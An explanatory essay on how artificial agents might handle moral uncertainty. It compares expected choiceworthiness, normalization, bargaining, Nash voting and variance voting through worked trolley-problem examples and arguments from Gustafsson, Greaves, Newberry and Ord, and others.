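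The rule also lets a theory with 51% credence override all the others, however much is at stake according to them, so the agent behaves exactly as it would under "my favourite theory". Szabo and colleagues accept that this may seem a serious drawback, and they expect a moderate amount of trimming to be the best compromise.

Their definition is also more lenient than it looks. A fanatical rule has to be vulnerable whatever theories and options the agent starts with, so a single case of resistance is enough to clear it. The highest median passes because it resists whenever one theory has a majority. Without a majority, a theory with 1% credence can still take control:

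| | Credence | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 49.5% | 10 | 9 |
| Deontology | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| A third theory | 1% | −20 | 20 |

Without the third theory, the medians are 5 for X and 4.5 for Y, so the agent chooses X. Adding the third theory lowers X's median to 0 and raises Y's to 9, so the agent switches to Y, even though Y is worse than X under utilitarianism and equal to it under deontology. MEC would choose X here, by 4.75 to 4.66. A barely believed theory can therefore still determine the choice under a method that is "not fanatical" in the formal sense.

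### Does normalization solve the problem?

Normalizing the robot's theories over the two rooms switches its choice from the right room to the left. Range normalization sets the gap between the rooms to 1 under each theory, so the left room scores 0.99 and the right room 0.01. Under variance normalization, the scores are 0.98 and −0.98. With either method, the robot would choose the right room only if its credence in deontology were more than half.

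Szabo and colleagues reject this solution. They argue that the large numbers represent the force of a duty and so cannot simply be "normalised away". They point out that international law forbids torture whatever the consequences, and that the stakes under utilitarianism can also be enormous when effects on the distant future count. Their mathematics assumes that the theories already share a scale, with the same unit and zero. The only change it allows is multiplying every theory's scores by the same number.

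The reply is correct on that assumption, but the assumption also makes MEC's choice easier to defend. If the true ratio of the stakes is 9,000 to 1, entering the right room is a reasonable precaution, and a critic has to explain why the robot should disregard real stakes. If there is no true ratio, the 9,000 comes from the designer's choice of units, and normalization is a sensible remedy. Szabo and colleagues based the scores on similar examples in the philosophical literature, but that does not show that the two theories share a scale.

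Broad normalization, which sets each theory's scale over all the decisions the agent might face, gives less protection. Consider a theory on which one kind of act is wrong and all other options are equally good. If that act makes up one in a million of the options, the gap between doing it and not doing it is about 1,000 of the theory's standard deviations. Weighted by 1% credence, the gap counts for 10, which is enough to outweigh a theory with 99% credence unless the gap between the options is also extremely large on that theory's normalized scale. Equal say produces this result by design, because the single-issue theory has no influence on any other decision, but a designer might not expect a theory with 1% credence to control a rare but important choice.

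### Theories with no limit on value

Normalization works less well for theories that set no limit on how good or bad things can be. Range normalization would divide such a theory's scores by infinity, which reduces every ordinary difference between options to zero. Variance normalization works only if extreme options are rare enough to keep the variance finite, and even then the theory may lose its influence on ordinary choices.

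Suppose a theory scores options at 2, 4, 8 and so on, with each level half as common as the one before. If the designer cuts the list off at some maximum and gives the small leftover weight to a score of 0, the choice of maximum determines how much an ordinary decision counts:

| Highest score allowed | Standard deviation | Gap between scores of 2 and 4, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 44 | 0.045 |
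| About 1 million | 1,448 | 0.0014 |
| About 1 billion | 46,341 | 0.00004 |

A rival theory that forbids half of all options has a gap of two standard deviations between a forbidden option and a permitted one. At 1% credence, that gap has a weight of 0.02. The first theory, at 99% credence, wins the ordinary choice if the maximum is 1,024 but loses it if the maximum is a million. The rival then takes control, even though it assigns no extreme values, because extreme possibilities use up the first theory's share of influence. A single catastrophic option had a similar effect in a trolley experiment by Ecoffet and Lehman.

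Infinite values cause a different problem. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which the lie is worth 9.99. He has 1% credence in a theory that bans lying absolutely, and the most natural way to represent such a ban is to score a lie at minus infinity. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is then minus infinity, as it would be for any credence in the ban above zero.

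Ross considered either accepting the conclusion or giving such theories zero credence, or a credence smaller than any positive number. MacAskill and colleagues reject both responses. Zero credence would mean that no evidence could ever change Doug's mind, even if all his intellectual peers came to accept absolutism after long reflection. Accepting the conclusion does not help, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. Both options then score minus infinity. If he also has some credence that each option is infinitely right, neither has a defined score, so MEC cannot rank them.

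MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem. Someone who gives any credence to an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter faces a similar calculation. They expect the same solution to work for both, though they don't think anyone has found a fully satisfactory one. They also suggest two ways to reduce the problem in moral cases. Doug could treat absolutism as a theory that only ranks options and use its Borda scores. Or he could assume that the two theories agree about how bad a lie is instead of how good it is to save a life, which makes saving a life infinitely more important on utilitarianism than on absolutism. They find this second scaling less natural, but if Doug gives it at least 1/99 of the credence he has in absolutism, he should lie according to MEC.

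If a learning agent's reward for lying were minus infinity, every action with any chance of leading to a lie would have a Q-value of minus infinity. The designer would have to use a large finite penalty instead, and its size would determine how much credence the ban on lying needs to take control.

### Bargaining and voting by lottery

Bargaining seems well protected against fanaticism. As Newberry and Ord point out, a theory's seats in the moral parliament depend only on credence, so it does not gain votes by treating more decisions as momentous. The Nash bargaining solution also does not depend on the units of the scores. If the fallback is each theory's worst score, the robot would enter the right room with a probability of only 1%.

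Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that this protection depends on the fallback. Suppose theory 1 prefers option a₁ and theory 2, which has very little credence, prefers a₂. The Nash rule selects a₂ for certain if

C₂/C₁ > [(W₁(a₁) − W₁(a₂)) / (W₁(a₂) − W₁(d))] × [(W₂(a₂) − W₂(d)) / (W₂(a₂) − W₂(a₁))]

The first factor is small when the fallback d is far worse than both a₁ and a₂ under theory 1. If the robot's fallback scores −102 under utilitarianism and −10,000 under deontology, the right-hand side is 1/100 × 1, just below the credence ratio of 1/99, so the robot enters the right room for certain. Choosing the left room would raise utilitarianism's gain over the fallback by only 1%, from 100 to 101, but would cut deontology's gain to zero.

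Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the Nash rule resists fanaticism somewhat better than MEC but is "not completely immune". They think it is unclear whether the condition holds in the real cases that worry people, because that depends on how one chooses the fallback.

Rules that choose the deciding theory at random can also give control to a theory with very little credence, because repeated draws give it many chances to be chosen. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine an agent with access to a "doomsday button", such as an action that shuts down the internet forever. Pressing it is a disaster according to theories with 99.9% of the credence, but a theory on which all technology is bad, with 0.1%, favours it. Under random dictatorship, the agent has a 0.1% chance of pressing the button each time it draws a theory. The probability that it has pressed the button reaches 50% after 693 draws and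 99.995% after 10,000. An agent that draws at every time step would soon make that many draws, and a single press is enough because the action is irreversible.

Ecoffet and Lehman think any random voting system that gives theories influence in proportion to their credences faces this objection. The designer could draw once, before deployment, to choose the agent's whole policy. But different teams might deploy thousands of agents, each with its own draw, and every update to an agent's credences would require another draw.

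The objection also applies to the Nash rule when it allows lotteries. If the third theory cares only about the button and the fallback is each theory's worst score, the solution gives the button a probability of exactly 0.1%. A probability of zero would leave that theory with no gain and make the Nash product zero. Newberry and Ord's parliament avoids the danger because it never holds its lottery.

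### Can any rule avoid fanaticism at an acceptable cost?

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every way of avoiding fanaticism has serious drawbacks. In their example, God has given a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering swaps, each for ten times as many years at 99.9% of the previous probability. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day.

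The story leaves three possibilities, all of which Beckstead and Thomas find hard to accept. On a reckless theory, a sure thing, however good, is worth trading for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. On a timid theory, some slight reduction in probability is not worth accepting, however much larger the payoff becomes. The third possibility is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

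The choice is similar for rules for moral uncertainty, with credences in place of probabilities. MEC is reckless if the stakes under a theory can be unlimited. The trimmed mean is timid and closely resembles a view that Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst outcomes, except to break ties, when their combined probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the dying person would stop trading after about 2,300 swaps, no matter what finite number of years the next ticket offered.

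The moral parliament can violate transitivity. Newberry and Ord show this with three equally credible theories that rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. In separate votes, two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord regard such cycles as almost a necessary consequence of avoiding fanaticism. Narrow normalization can produce cycles too.

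Beckstead and Thomas give several arguments against timidity. One starts with a plan that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An improved plan saves 10,000 but has a 1% failure rate, and saves 999 if it fails. The next plan saves 100,000 or, if it fails, 998. Each plan looks clearly better than the last. After 1,000 steps, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people but saves nobody if it fails. By transitivity, this plan is better than the original, but a timid theory may have to deny that.

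Timid theories can also make a choice depend on events it cannot affect. If value has an upper limit, how much good an agent can do may depend on how many happy lives there have been in distant galaxies, since those lives may already have brought the total close to the limit.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that if an agent handles moral uncertainty by maximizing expected utility, any credence at all in a reckless theory makes it reckless. Such an agent cannot escape the dilemma just by having more credence in timid theories.

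The 2024 blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* argues that people can reasonably set formal decision theory aside when it leads to paradox. A person can do this case by case, but the designer of an artificial agent would have to specify in advance when the agent should stop following its rule and what it should do instead.

Some of what looks like fanaticism may be good judgment. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider someone who is almost certain of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, and who could kill one person for a somewhat greater good. She may be right to refuse because she has a slight credence that killing is gravely wrong. Her refusal has the same structure as the robot's choice of the right-hand room. Anyone who approves of only one of these choices needs to say how much higher the stakes must be to make up for a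 given low credence.

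## When does the agent ignore the stakes or refuse to compromise?

A rule can also give a theory too little influence when a lot is at stake, as "my favourite theory" does. Ecoffet and Lehman call this stakes insensitivity. They also describe a flaw called "No Compromise", in which the agent picks only options that are some theory's favourite, even when another option scores well on all of them. They tested Nash voting and variance voting for both flaws.

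### One dilemma, one budget

In the original trolley problem, utilitarianism rates both options equally when X, the number of people on the track, is 1, so any credence in deontology above zero should decide the choice. As X rises, the agent should need less credence in utilitarianism to switch.

The Nash voting agent instead followed whichever theory had more credence, whatever the value of X. Such an agent would kill one person to save two if it had 51% credence in utilitarianism, but would let ten people die rather than kill one if it had 49%.

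With only one decision to vote on, neither subagent has an incentive to hold back votes, so both use their whole budgets whether switching saves one life on balance or nine. The credences therefore determine the outcome.

Voters behave differently when votes cost them something they value. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, describe one system in which voters pay for votes with money and another in which they spend a fixed budget of credits. Suppose a voter gains u from winning and expects each extra vote to raise the chance of winning by q. If v votes cost αv² in money, buying them is worth

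quv − αv²

Under quadratic voting, a voter's net benefit is highest at v = qu/2α votes, so a voter with twice as much at stake buys twice as many. With a fixed budget of credits, the cost term disappears. Georgescu and colleagues note that with one credit and one election, the system reduces to one person, one vote.

Nash voting could deduct choiceworthiness from subagents for the votes they cast. This would make them respond to the stakes, but it would also bring back the problem of units, as Shabadi and Mallik's penalty for bidding would.

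### Two dilemmas, one budget

Ecoffet and Lehman also trained an agent on two trolley problems per episode, without refilling the budgets in between. The program drew a new X for the second problem, so the subagents did not know its stakes when they voted on the first. The agent's first decision now depended partly on X, because when few people were on the track, the subagents benefited from saving votes for a second dilemma that would probably matter more.

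Casella worked out this logic in *Storable votes* (2005) for committees such as the Governing Council of the European Central Bank. In the simplest case, two members vote at two meetings. They each get one vote per meeting and may save the first for the second meeting, where they cast every vote they have. At the first meeting, a member should vote only if the decision matters at least as much to them as an average one. If a decision's importance is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the cutoff is 0.5, and each member's expected benefit is 12.5% higher than under ordinary voting. With only one meeting, storable votes and ordinary voting are identical.

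An idealized version of the trolley experiment shows that sharing a budget across two dilemmas has a limited effect. Suppose the subagents vote once per dilemma and utilitarianism has credence p. The utilitarian subagent can split its budget evenly, which gives it a weight of p/2 in each dilemma. The deontological subagent can put a weight of at most 1 − p into either. If p is above two-thirds, utilitarianism therefore wins both dilemmas, whatever the stakes. By the same argument, deontology wins both if p is below one-third, so the stakes can matter only when p is between one-third and two-thirds.

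If n dilemmas share a budget, the upper limit rises to n/(n + 1), which is 91% for ten dilemmas, so longer episodes give a low-credence theory a better chance to win the decisions that matter most to it. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) found a similar pattern among human voters, where a minority could win occasionally by saving up votes, but only when it felt strongly and the majority did not.

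According to *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, voters should cast more votes the more they care about a decision, but the exact equilibrium strategies are difficult to calculate. Ecoffet and Lehman's subagents had to learn theirs by trial and error. Training was unstable, and the boundary between switching and doing nothing was irregular. The experiment is good evidence that a shared budget makes stakes matter, but it gives little indication of how much.

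### Where variance voting gets its sensitivity

The variance voting agent responded to X even with a single dilemma. One reason is that the program calculates each theory's votes from its Q-values, which prevents inflated votes for a theory with little at stake. This sensitivity also requires averaging the variance over many situations, as a calculation for the two-option problem shows.

If two options differ by g, each is g/2 away from their mean, so the standard deviation is g/2. The gap between switching and doing nothing is X − 1 on utilitarianism and 1 on deontology. An agent that normalizes within this one choice divides each gap by half of itself:

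- Utilitarianism: (X − 1) ÷ (X − 1)/2 = 2
- Deontology: 1 ÷ 1/2 = 2

The agent's choice no longer depends on X. The agent switches whenever p is above 50%, as it would under Nash voting. Range normalization within one choice gives the same result. Methods that normalize a language model's rewards separately for each prompt have a similarly narrow scope.

Now suppose the agent averages the variance over its training episodes, in which X varies evenly from 1 to 10. The average of (X − 1)² is 27, so the spreads are √27/2 for utilitarianism and 1/2 for deontology. The agent switches when

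p(X − 1) ÷ (√27/2) > (1 − p) ÷ (1/2)

which simplifies to

p > √27 / (X − 1 + √27)

| People on the track (X) | Credence needed, normalizing within the choice | Credence needed, averaging over X from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 84% |
| 5 | 50% | 57% |
| 10 | 50% | 37% |

These thresholds are for an idealized agent that makes one choice between two options. Ecoffet and Lehman's agent had four possible moves at each of several steps, so its thresholds may differ somewhat.

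The formula compares each dilemma with a typical one from training. The typical utilitarian gap is √27, or about 5.2, so the threshold is 50% when X is about 6.2. Dilemmas with fewer people count as minor, so the agent needs 84% credence in utilitarianism before it will kill one person to save two. Under MEC with the original scores, it needs only 50%.

What counts as typical depends on which training episodes the designer chooses. If X ranged from 1 to 100 in training, the credence in utilitarianism needed to save ten people would rise from 37% to 86%, even though the dilemma and the theories stayed the same. An agent can also meet emergencies larger than any it saw in training. If its scale came from the range 1 to 10, it would divert a trolley from 1,000 people at a credence of only 0.5%, and its sensitivity to stakes would start to look like fanaticism.

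### Skipping the middle option

In the three-option trolley problem, switching is the compromise between pushing the large man, which utilitarianism ranks first, and doing nothing, which deontology ranks first. Ecoffet and Lehman thought a good rule should switch when the credences in the two theories are close. Apart from minor artefacts, the Nash voting agent only pushed or did nothing.

A subagent whose theory has most of the credence does not need to compromise. Suppose the utilitarian subagent, whose theory has credence p, puts its whole budget of 1 on pushing, which gives pushing a lead of p. With an absolute-value cost, the deontological subagent can vote for another option, vote against pushing, or do some of each, but it can reduce the lead by at most 1 − p. If p is above 50%, pushing wins.

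Nash voting can miss very good compromises. Ecoffet and Lehman give an example with three actions, which one theory scores at 0, 99 and 100 and the other at 100, 99 and 0. They use it to criticize random dictatorship, but Nash voting would not choose the middle action either. Variance voting would choose it at any credence in either theory between 1% and 99%.

The argument depends on one theory having a majority of the credence, which is always the case with two theories unless they tie. Suppose instead that three theories have credences of 40%, 30% and 30%, and that the two smaller ones both rank a compromise above the largest theory's favourite. If their subagents both vote for the compromise, it wins by 60% to 40%. Neither would gain by switching its vote to its own favourite, because the largest theory's favourite would then win. Nash voting can therefore produce compromises among three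 or more theories, though Ecoffet and Lehman did not test this.

The researchers suspected that the subagents' knowledge of their opponents was part of the problem. In another experiment, the program randomly assigned each subagent to utilitarianism, deontology or an "altered" deontology during training. The altered version scores pushing at −1, switching at −4 and doing nothing at 0. Its only purpose is to keep the subagents from knowing whom they face, and it is not meant to be a plausible theory. When a utilitarian subagent later faced a deontological one, the agent sometimes switched.

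Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that tactical voting partly causes the lack of compromise. The evidence is weak because it comes from one of the unstable runs. A majority can also secure its favourite in a single vote against any opponent, so knowing the opponent should make no difference there. That knowledge may matter in the grid, where a subagent must decide when to use its budget.

The few compromises that appeared under a quadratic cost were probably training noise. But real compromise is possible with that cost, because defending one option against two rivals takes more votes than attacking it with one rival. In a single vote on three options, a theory needs more than about 54% of the credence to guarantee that its favourite wins. Georgescu and colleagues similarly prove that an option can lose a quadratic vote even if half the voters rank it first.

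Variance voting produced compromises reliably. The agent switched when the credences were fairly close, and it did so over a wider range as X rose. An idealized calculation, again averaging the variance over X from 1 to 10, gives these ranges:

| People on the track (X) | Agent switches when p is between |
|---|---|
| 3 | 57% and 80% |
| 5 | 31% and 80% |
| 10 | 14% and 80% |

The upper limit stays the same because X makes no difference to the choice between pushing and switching.

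### Compromises that no weighted sum can reach

Variance voting still adds up weighted scores, which rules out some compromises. Newberry and Ord explain why using a graph with one theory's score on each axis. Options with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, so a compromise can win only if it lies on or above the line joining the two theories' favourites.

In the three-option trolley problem, switching is above that line only when X is greater than 2⅓. The training program drew X from a continuous range, so it sometimes produced values such as 2.2. At that value both theories still rank switching second, but no combination of credence and exchange rate makes it the top choice.

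Newberry and Ord count this against MEC and think a moral parliament would be better at finding such compromises. But the parliament would have difficulty too, because its delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome. Every point on the line represents a lottery between the two favourites, so if a compromise lies below the line, some lottery scores higher on both theories. The delegates would do better to agree on that lottery.

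### How much should stakes count?

Ignoring the stakes looks plainly wrong in some cases. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. This person likes vegetarian food almost as much as meat, so giving up meat seems sensible. An agent using Nash voting for this decision alone would eat meat.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that such examples assume what is in dispute. Saying that one theory has more at stake than another requires comparing differences in value across theories. Without a way to make that comparison, we can say only that the theories disagree and that we have more credence in one of them.

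Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that stakes can also be high in a second sense, which needs no exchange rate between theories. A decision may be much more important than a typical one according to the same theory. The stakes are higher on one theory than on another if the decision is more important relative to that theory's typical decision. Averaging the variance over many dilemmas measures stakes in this sense.

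Gustafsson's own argument shows what it costs to ignore them. Suppose an agent is evenly split between theory 1 and theory 2 and is about to read a new argument, which will raise its credence in one of them to 60%. If the argument supports theory 1, the agent will face choice A. If it supports theory 2, the agent will face choice B:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice A: go up | 5 | 1 |
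| Choice A: go down | 4 | 4 |
| Choice B: go up | 1 | 5 |
| Choice B: go down | 4 | 4 |

In each choice, going up ranks higher under the theory with 60% credence, so an agent using "my favourite theory" goes up both times. So does an agent using the Borda count or narrow range or variance normalization. If theory 1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the new argument will support it. Always going up is then worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on theory 1 and, by symmetry, on theory 2. Always going down is worth 4 on both. The agent therefore follows a plan that is worse on both theories, which is a mistake even if nobody can compare the theories.

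An agent that averages the variance over both choices avoids the mistake. The theories then have the same spread, so going up in choice A gains 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the agent goes down. The same calculation applies to choice B.

Gustafsson accepts that normalizing over all the available plans would avoid the loss, but objects that a choice should not depend on options the agent can no longer reach. In a trained agent, this dependence arises because past training episodes set the scale, which is how a wider range of X could raise the threshold for saving ten people from 37% to 86%. Gustafsson argues that no rule avoids both problems without comparing theories. If a designer has no exchange rate between theories, depending on training episodes seems the lesser problem, because the designer can choose episodes that resemble the decisions the agent will face.

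### Bargaining over one dilemma at a time

In small-world bargaining, the agent settles each decision separately, so it also ignores which decisions matter most to which theory. Suppose an agent with 60% credence in utilitarianism faces two versions of the original trolley problem, one with two people on the track and one with ten. It uses the Nash bargaining solution, with each theory's worst score as the fallback.

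If it bargains over each dilemma separately, it switches with a probability of 60% both times. If it bargains over both together, it switches for the ten people and does nothing for the two. These are the theories' total gains over the fallback:

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bargains | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| One bargain over both | 9.0 | 1.0 |

Deontology assigns equal stakes to the two dilemmas, while utilitarianism assigns nine times as much to the second. A trade across the dilemmas could therefore benefit both theories, but bargaining over each dilemma separately rules it out. In the two-dilemma version of Nash voting, a shared budget partly substitutes for such a trade, because the subagents can save votes for the more important dilemma. However, they cannot make agreements, and they vote on the first dilemma before they know what the second will be.

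Newberry and Ord see the same difficulty for the moral parliament. If it makes decisions one at a time, it can end up with a series that every theory ranks below another available series.

Variance voting can reach the better outcome while handling each dilemma separately. With the scale averaged over X from 1 to 10, an agent with 60% credence in utilitarianism switches for ten people but not for two, the same choices it makes under the joint bargain.

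## What happens when options are added or choices come in sequence?

Averaging a theory's spread over many situations makes variance voting sensitive to the stakes. It also makes the agent's decisions depend on options it never takes, because those options count towards the spread. This conflicts with a condition from voting theory, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If an agent chooses A over B, it may switch to a third option when offered one, but the offer should not make it choose B, because the new option has no bearing on whether A is better than B.

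In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that IIA conflicts with two other modest-looking conditions, which Ecoffet and Lehman apply to moral theories:

- Non-dictatorship: the outcome does not depend only on a single theory picked in advance.
- Pareto: if every theory ranks A above B, the agent does not choose B.

With three or more options, no deterministic rule that uses only the theories' rankings can satisfy Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship together. "My favourite theory" satisfies Pareto and IIA but makes one theory a dictator. MEC with a fixed exchange rate satisfies all three, since adding an option leaves the other options' sums unchanged. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses information that rankings omit, namely how the gap between two options on one theory compares in size with the gap on another. Normalization methods derive this comparison from the options,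 so changing the options can change it.

Variance voting satisfies the Pareto condition. Once training has settled, it ranks actions by a weighted sum of their Q-values with positive weights, so an action with higher Q-values on every theory gets a higher total. Ecoffet and Lehman follow most of the literature in considering Pareto more important than independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). They suspect, but have not proved, that Nash voting satisfies IIA and that it violates Pareto because a Nash equilibrium can be bad for every player.

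Arrow's theorem does not cover rules that involve chance. Random dictatorship satisfies Pareto and IIA, and no theory is fixed in advance as the dictator, but it never compromises. In 2009 Sewell, MacKay and McLean designed a random rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions and can compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman's doomsday-button objection still applies to their rule.

MEC can violate Pareto if credences vary from option to option, and Szabo and Modgil prove this for a whole class of rules. Suppose every theory ranks B above A, but A's score on one theory is higher than B's score on another. MEC will choose A if the context shifts the credences used to evaluate A far enough towards the first theory, and those used to evaluate B far enough towards the second.

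### An option nobody chooses

To test variance voting for IIA, Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the original trolley problem:

| | Switch | Nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Both theories rank doomsday last, and the trained agent never chose it. Yet adding it changed many of the agent's decisions from switching to doing nothing, the option deontology favours.

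A calculation for a single choice, with X varying evenly from 1 to 10, shows why. Without doomsday, the spreads are 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. Adding doomsday multiplies the first by 54, to 140, and the second by only 9, to 4.5. One unit of deontological score used to count as much as 5.2 utilitarian units, and now it counts as much as 31. With five people on the track, switching is better than doing nothing by 4 on utilitarianism and worse by 1 on deontology. The agent therefore switches when

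4p/140 > (1 − p)/4.5

where p is its credence in utilitarianism. The threshold is 89%, up from 57%:

| People on the track (X) | Credence needed without doomsday | Credence needed with doomsday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 37% | 78% |

The grid version involves several moves, so the trained agent's thresholds may differ from these. Range normalization has the same weakness. If the agent averages each theory's range over the same episodes, the threshold for saving five people rises from 53% to 88%.

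The direction of the shift depends on how bad doomsday is under each theory. If doomsday scored about −58 under deontology, the threshold for five people would hardly move under variance voting. At −300, the threshold would fall to 20%. A designer who doesn't expect the agent to cause doomsday might not choose these numbers carefully, even though they affect every other decision.

The action can have this effect even in dilemmas where it isn't available. If only one training dilemma in a hundred includes it, the threshold for saving five people in the other ninety-nine is still 84%, because that one dilemma's variance is large enough to dominate the utilitarian average.

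### Why not delete the useless option?

Before calculating the spreads, the agent could discard any option that every theory ranks below some other option. This would work in the doomsday problem, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that it is fragile. If the designer adds a third theory that favours doomsday, even with very little credence, the agent must keep doomsday in the calculation, and the threshold for saving five people rises back to nearly 89%.

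They also suggest counting only the actions that the current policy takes, but have not tried it. A deterministic policy takes just one action in each state, so there would be no spread within the state to measure. They think a full solution may be impossible without other undesirable effects, because of Arrow's theorem.

Nash voting made the same decisions with and without doomsday. Only the votes a subagent casts count against its budget, and neither subagent has to cast votes against an action that the other also opposes. Both can still put their whole budgets into the choice between switching and doing nothing, so the theory with more credence wins as before. Nash voting is immune in this test because it is insensitive to stakes. Neither the size of the utilitarian loss from doomsday nor the number of people on the track affects its decisions.

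### Going round in circles

Narrow normalization, which resets the scale for each decision, can make an agent's preferences cyclic. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves this for every narrow method with one example:

| | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory R | 40% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Theory S | 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Theory T | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

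When only two options are available, narrow normalization makes the gap between them the same size on every theory, so the agent chooses the option favoured by the theories with more total credence. It chooses B over A with 70% of the credence, C over B with 70%, and A over C with 60%. If each swap carried a small penalty on every theory, the agent could trade A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up with A again but worse off on all three theories.

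The same example violates IIA. When all three options are available, the theories have equal spreads and the totals are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so the agent chooses C. If B becomes unavailable, the agent switches to A, even though it was not going to choose B.

Broad normalization removes the cycle by setting the exchange rate once. If the agent faces the three pairs equally often, the theories' spreads are equal and their scores can stay as they are. The agent now chooses C over A, because the gap between them is twice as large on theory R as on each of the others, and 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.3 + 0.3. Each option's total is the same whatever the alternatives, so ranking by totals cannot produce a cycle. This keeps the ranking stable when the available options vary between occasions, but a new option that enters the average, as doomsday did, still changes the exchange rate.

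### Decisions that add up badly

Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, also objected that range normalization can lead an agent to choose one course of action when another is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem to the narrow scope of Lockhart's version, which trades off the same two theories differently in different choices. An agent can therefore make a sequence of choices that every theory ranks below an available alternative.

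A simple case has three equally credible theories and three separate decisions about whether to act. Not acting scores 0 on every theory, and acting scores as follows:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act in decision 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Act in decision 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Act in decision 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In each decision, two-thirds of the credence favours acting, so an agent with narrow normalization acts every time, even though never acting would have been better according to all three theories. With broad normalization, the theories have equal spreads and each action has a negative total, so the agent never acts.

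"My favourite theory" would avoid this mistake. If the agent had slightly more credence in one theory than in the others, it would act only in the two decisions where that theory favours acting, which is the best plan according to that theory. Gustafsson once defended the rule but gave it up after finding a different kind of sequence, in which the agent's credences change along the way.

### Gustafsson's argument

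In the case of the agent about to read a new argument, going up is worth 5 on the theory that the argument supports and 1 on the other, while going down is worth 4 on both. The loss does not depend on credence in the supported theory rising to exactly 60%. If it rises to ½ + ε, then by the rules of probability the argument has a ½ + ε chance of supporting theory 1 if theory 1 is true. Always going up therefore has an expected value of 3 + 4ε on each theory, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below ¼. Each expected value assumes that one theory is true, so Gustafsson never has to compare value across theories.

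One odd feature of the case is that the new argument determines which choice the agent will face. Gustafsson removes it in a second version, where a coin toss picks one of two choices after the agent has read the argument:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1: go up | 7 | 1 |
| Choice 2: go up | 1 | 7 |
| Either choice: go down | 6 | 6 |

Suppose the argument raises one theory's credence to 60%. Under "my favourite theory", "my favourite option", the Borda count, or narrow range or variance normalization, the agent goes up if going up is better on that theory, and down otherwise. This plan is worth 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.3 on each theory, while always going down is worth 6.

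Gustafsson thinks the problem affects every rule that doesn't compare theories. Without comparisons, such a rule can use only two facts about a choice between two options: the theories disagree, and one has more credence. It seems the agent can then only follow the more credible theory. If it does so in each choice, ignoring options it can no longer reach, it follows the worse plan.

### Ways out

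One reply is that the agent should choose a plan at the start and stick to it. At that point neither theory recommends always going up, since each favours going up in only one of the two choices. Gustafsson objects that "my favourite theory" would then ignore the new moral evidence, and that nothing makes the starting point special. These objections are weaker for a trained agent, because its designer chooses a policy in advance and the policy can specify a different action for each set of credences.

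Someone might question the chance of ½ + ε. Whether a moral theory is true does not influence which arguments people publish, so perhaps the chance should stay at 50%. Always going up would then look even worse. Gustafsson still rejects this way of evaluating plans, because MEC would fail by that standard even when theories are comparable. In the example, credence in the supported theory rises to 75%. Going up is worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and going down is worth 2 and 6, so MEC favours going up, by 4 to 3. With a 50% chance, however, always going up is worth only 3 on each theory, while always going down is worth 4.

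Another reply is to normalize over all possible options instead of only the available ones. With infinitely many options, most Borda scores become infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Range normalization fails for theories that set no limit on how good or bad an option can be, and variance normalization needs weights for the options. Gustafsson finds it implausible that the right choice now depends on weights taken from the agent's prior. He also cites the economist Marcus Pivato's complaint that nothing justifies the weights except the need to make the method work. The Stanford Encyclopedia also expresses doubt that there is a principled way to choose them.

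The argument does not apply to MEC if its exchange rate stays fixed, even if the rate is arbitrary. All of MEC's choices then maximize the same weighted sum of the theories' expected values. A plan that was better on every theory would have a higher sum, so the agent would have chosen it already. Suppose a designer arbitrarily decides that one unit on theory 2 counts for ten on theory 1. In the first version of the case, with credence rising to 60%, the agent goes down if the argument supports theory 1 and up if it supports theory 2. Its plan is worth a lopsided 2.8 on theory 1 and 4.6 on theory 2, but no other plan is better on both.

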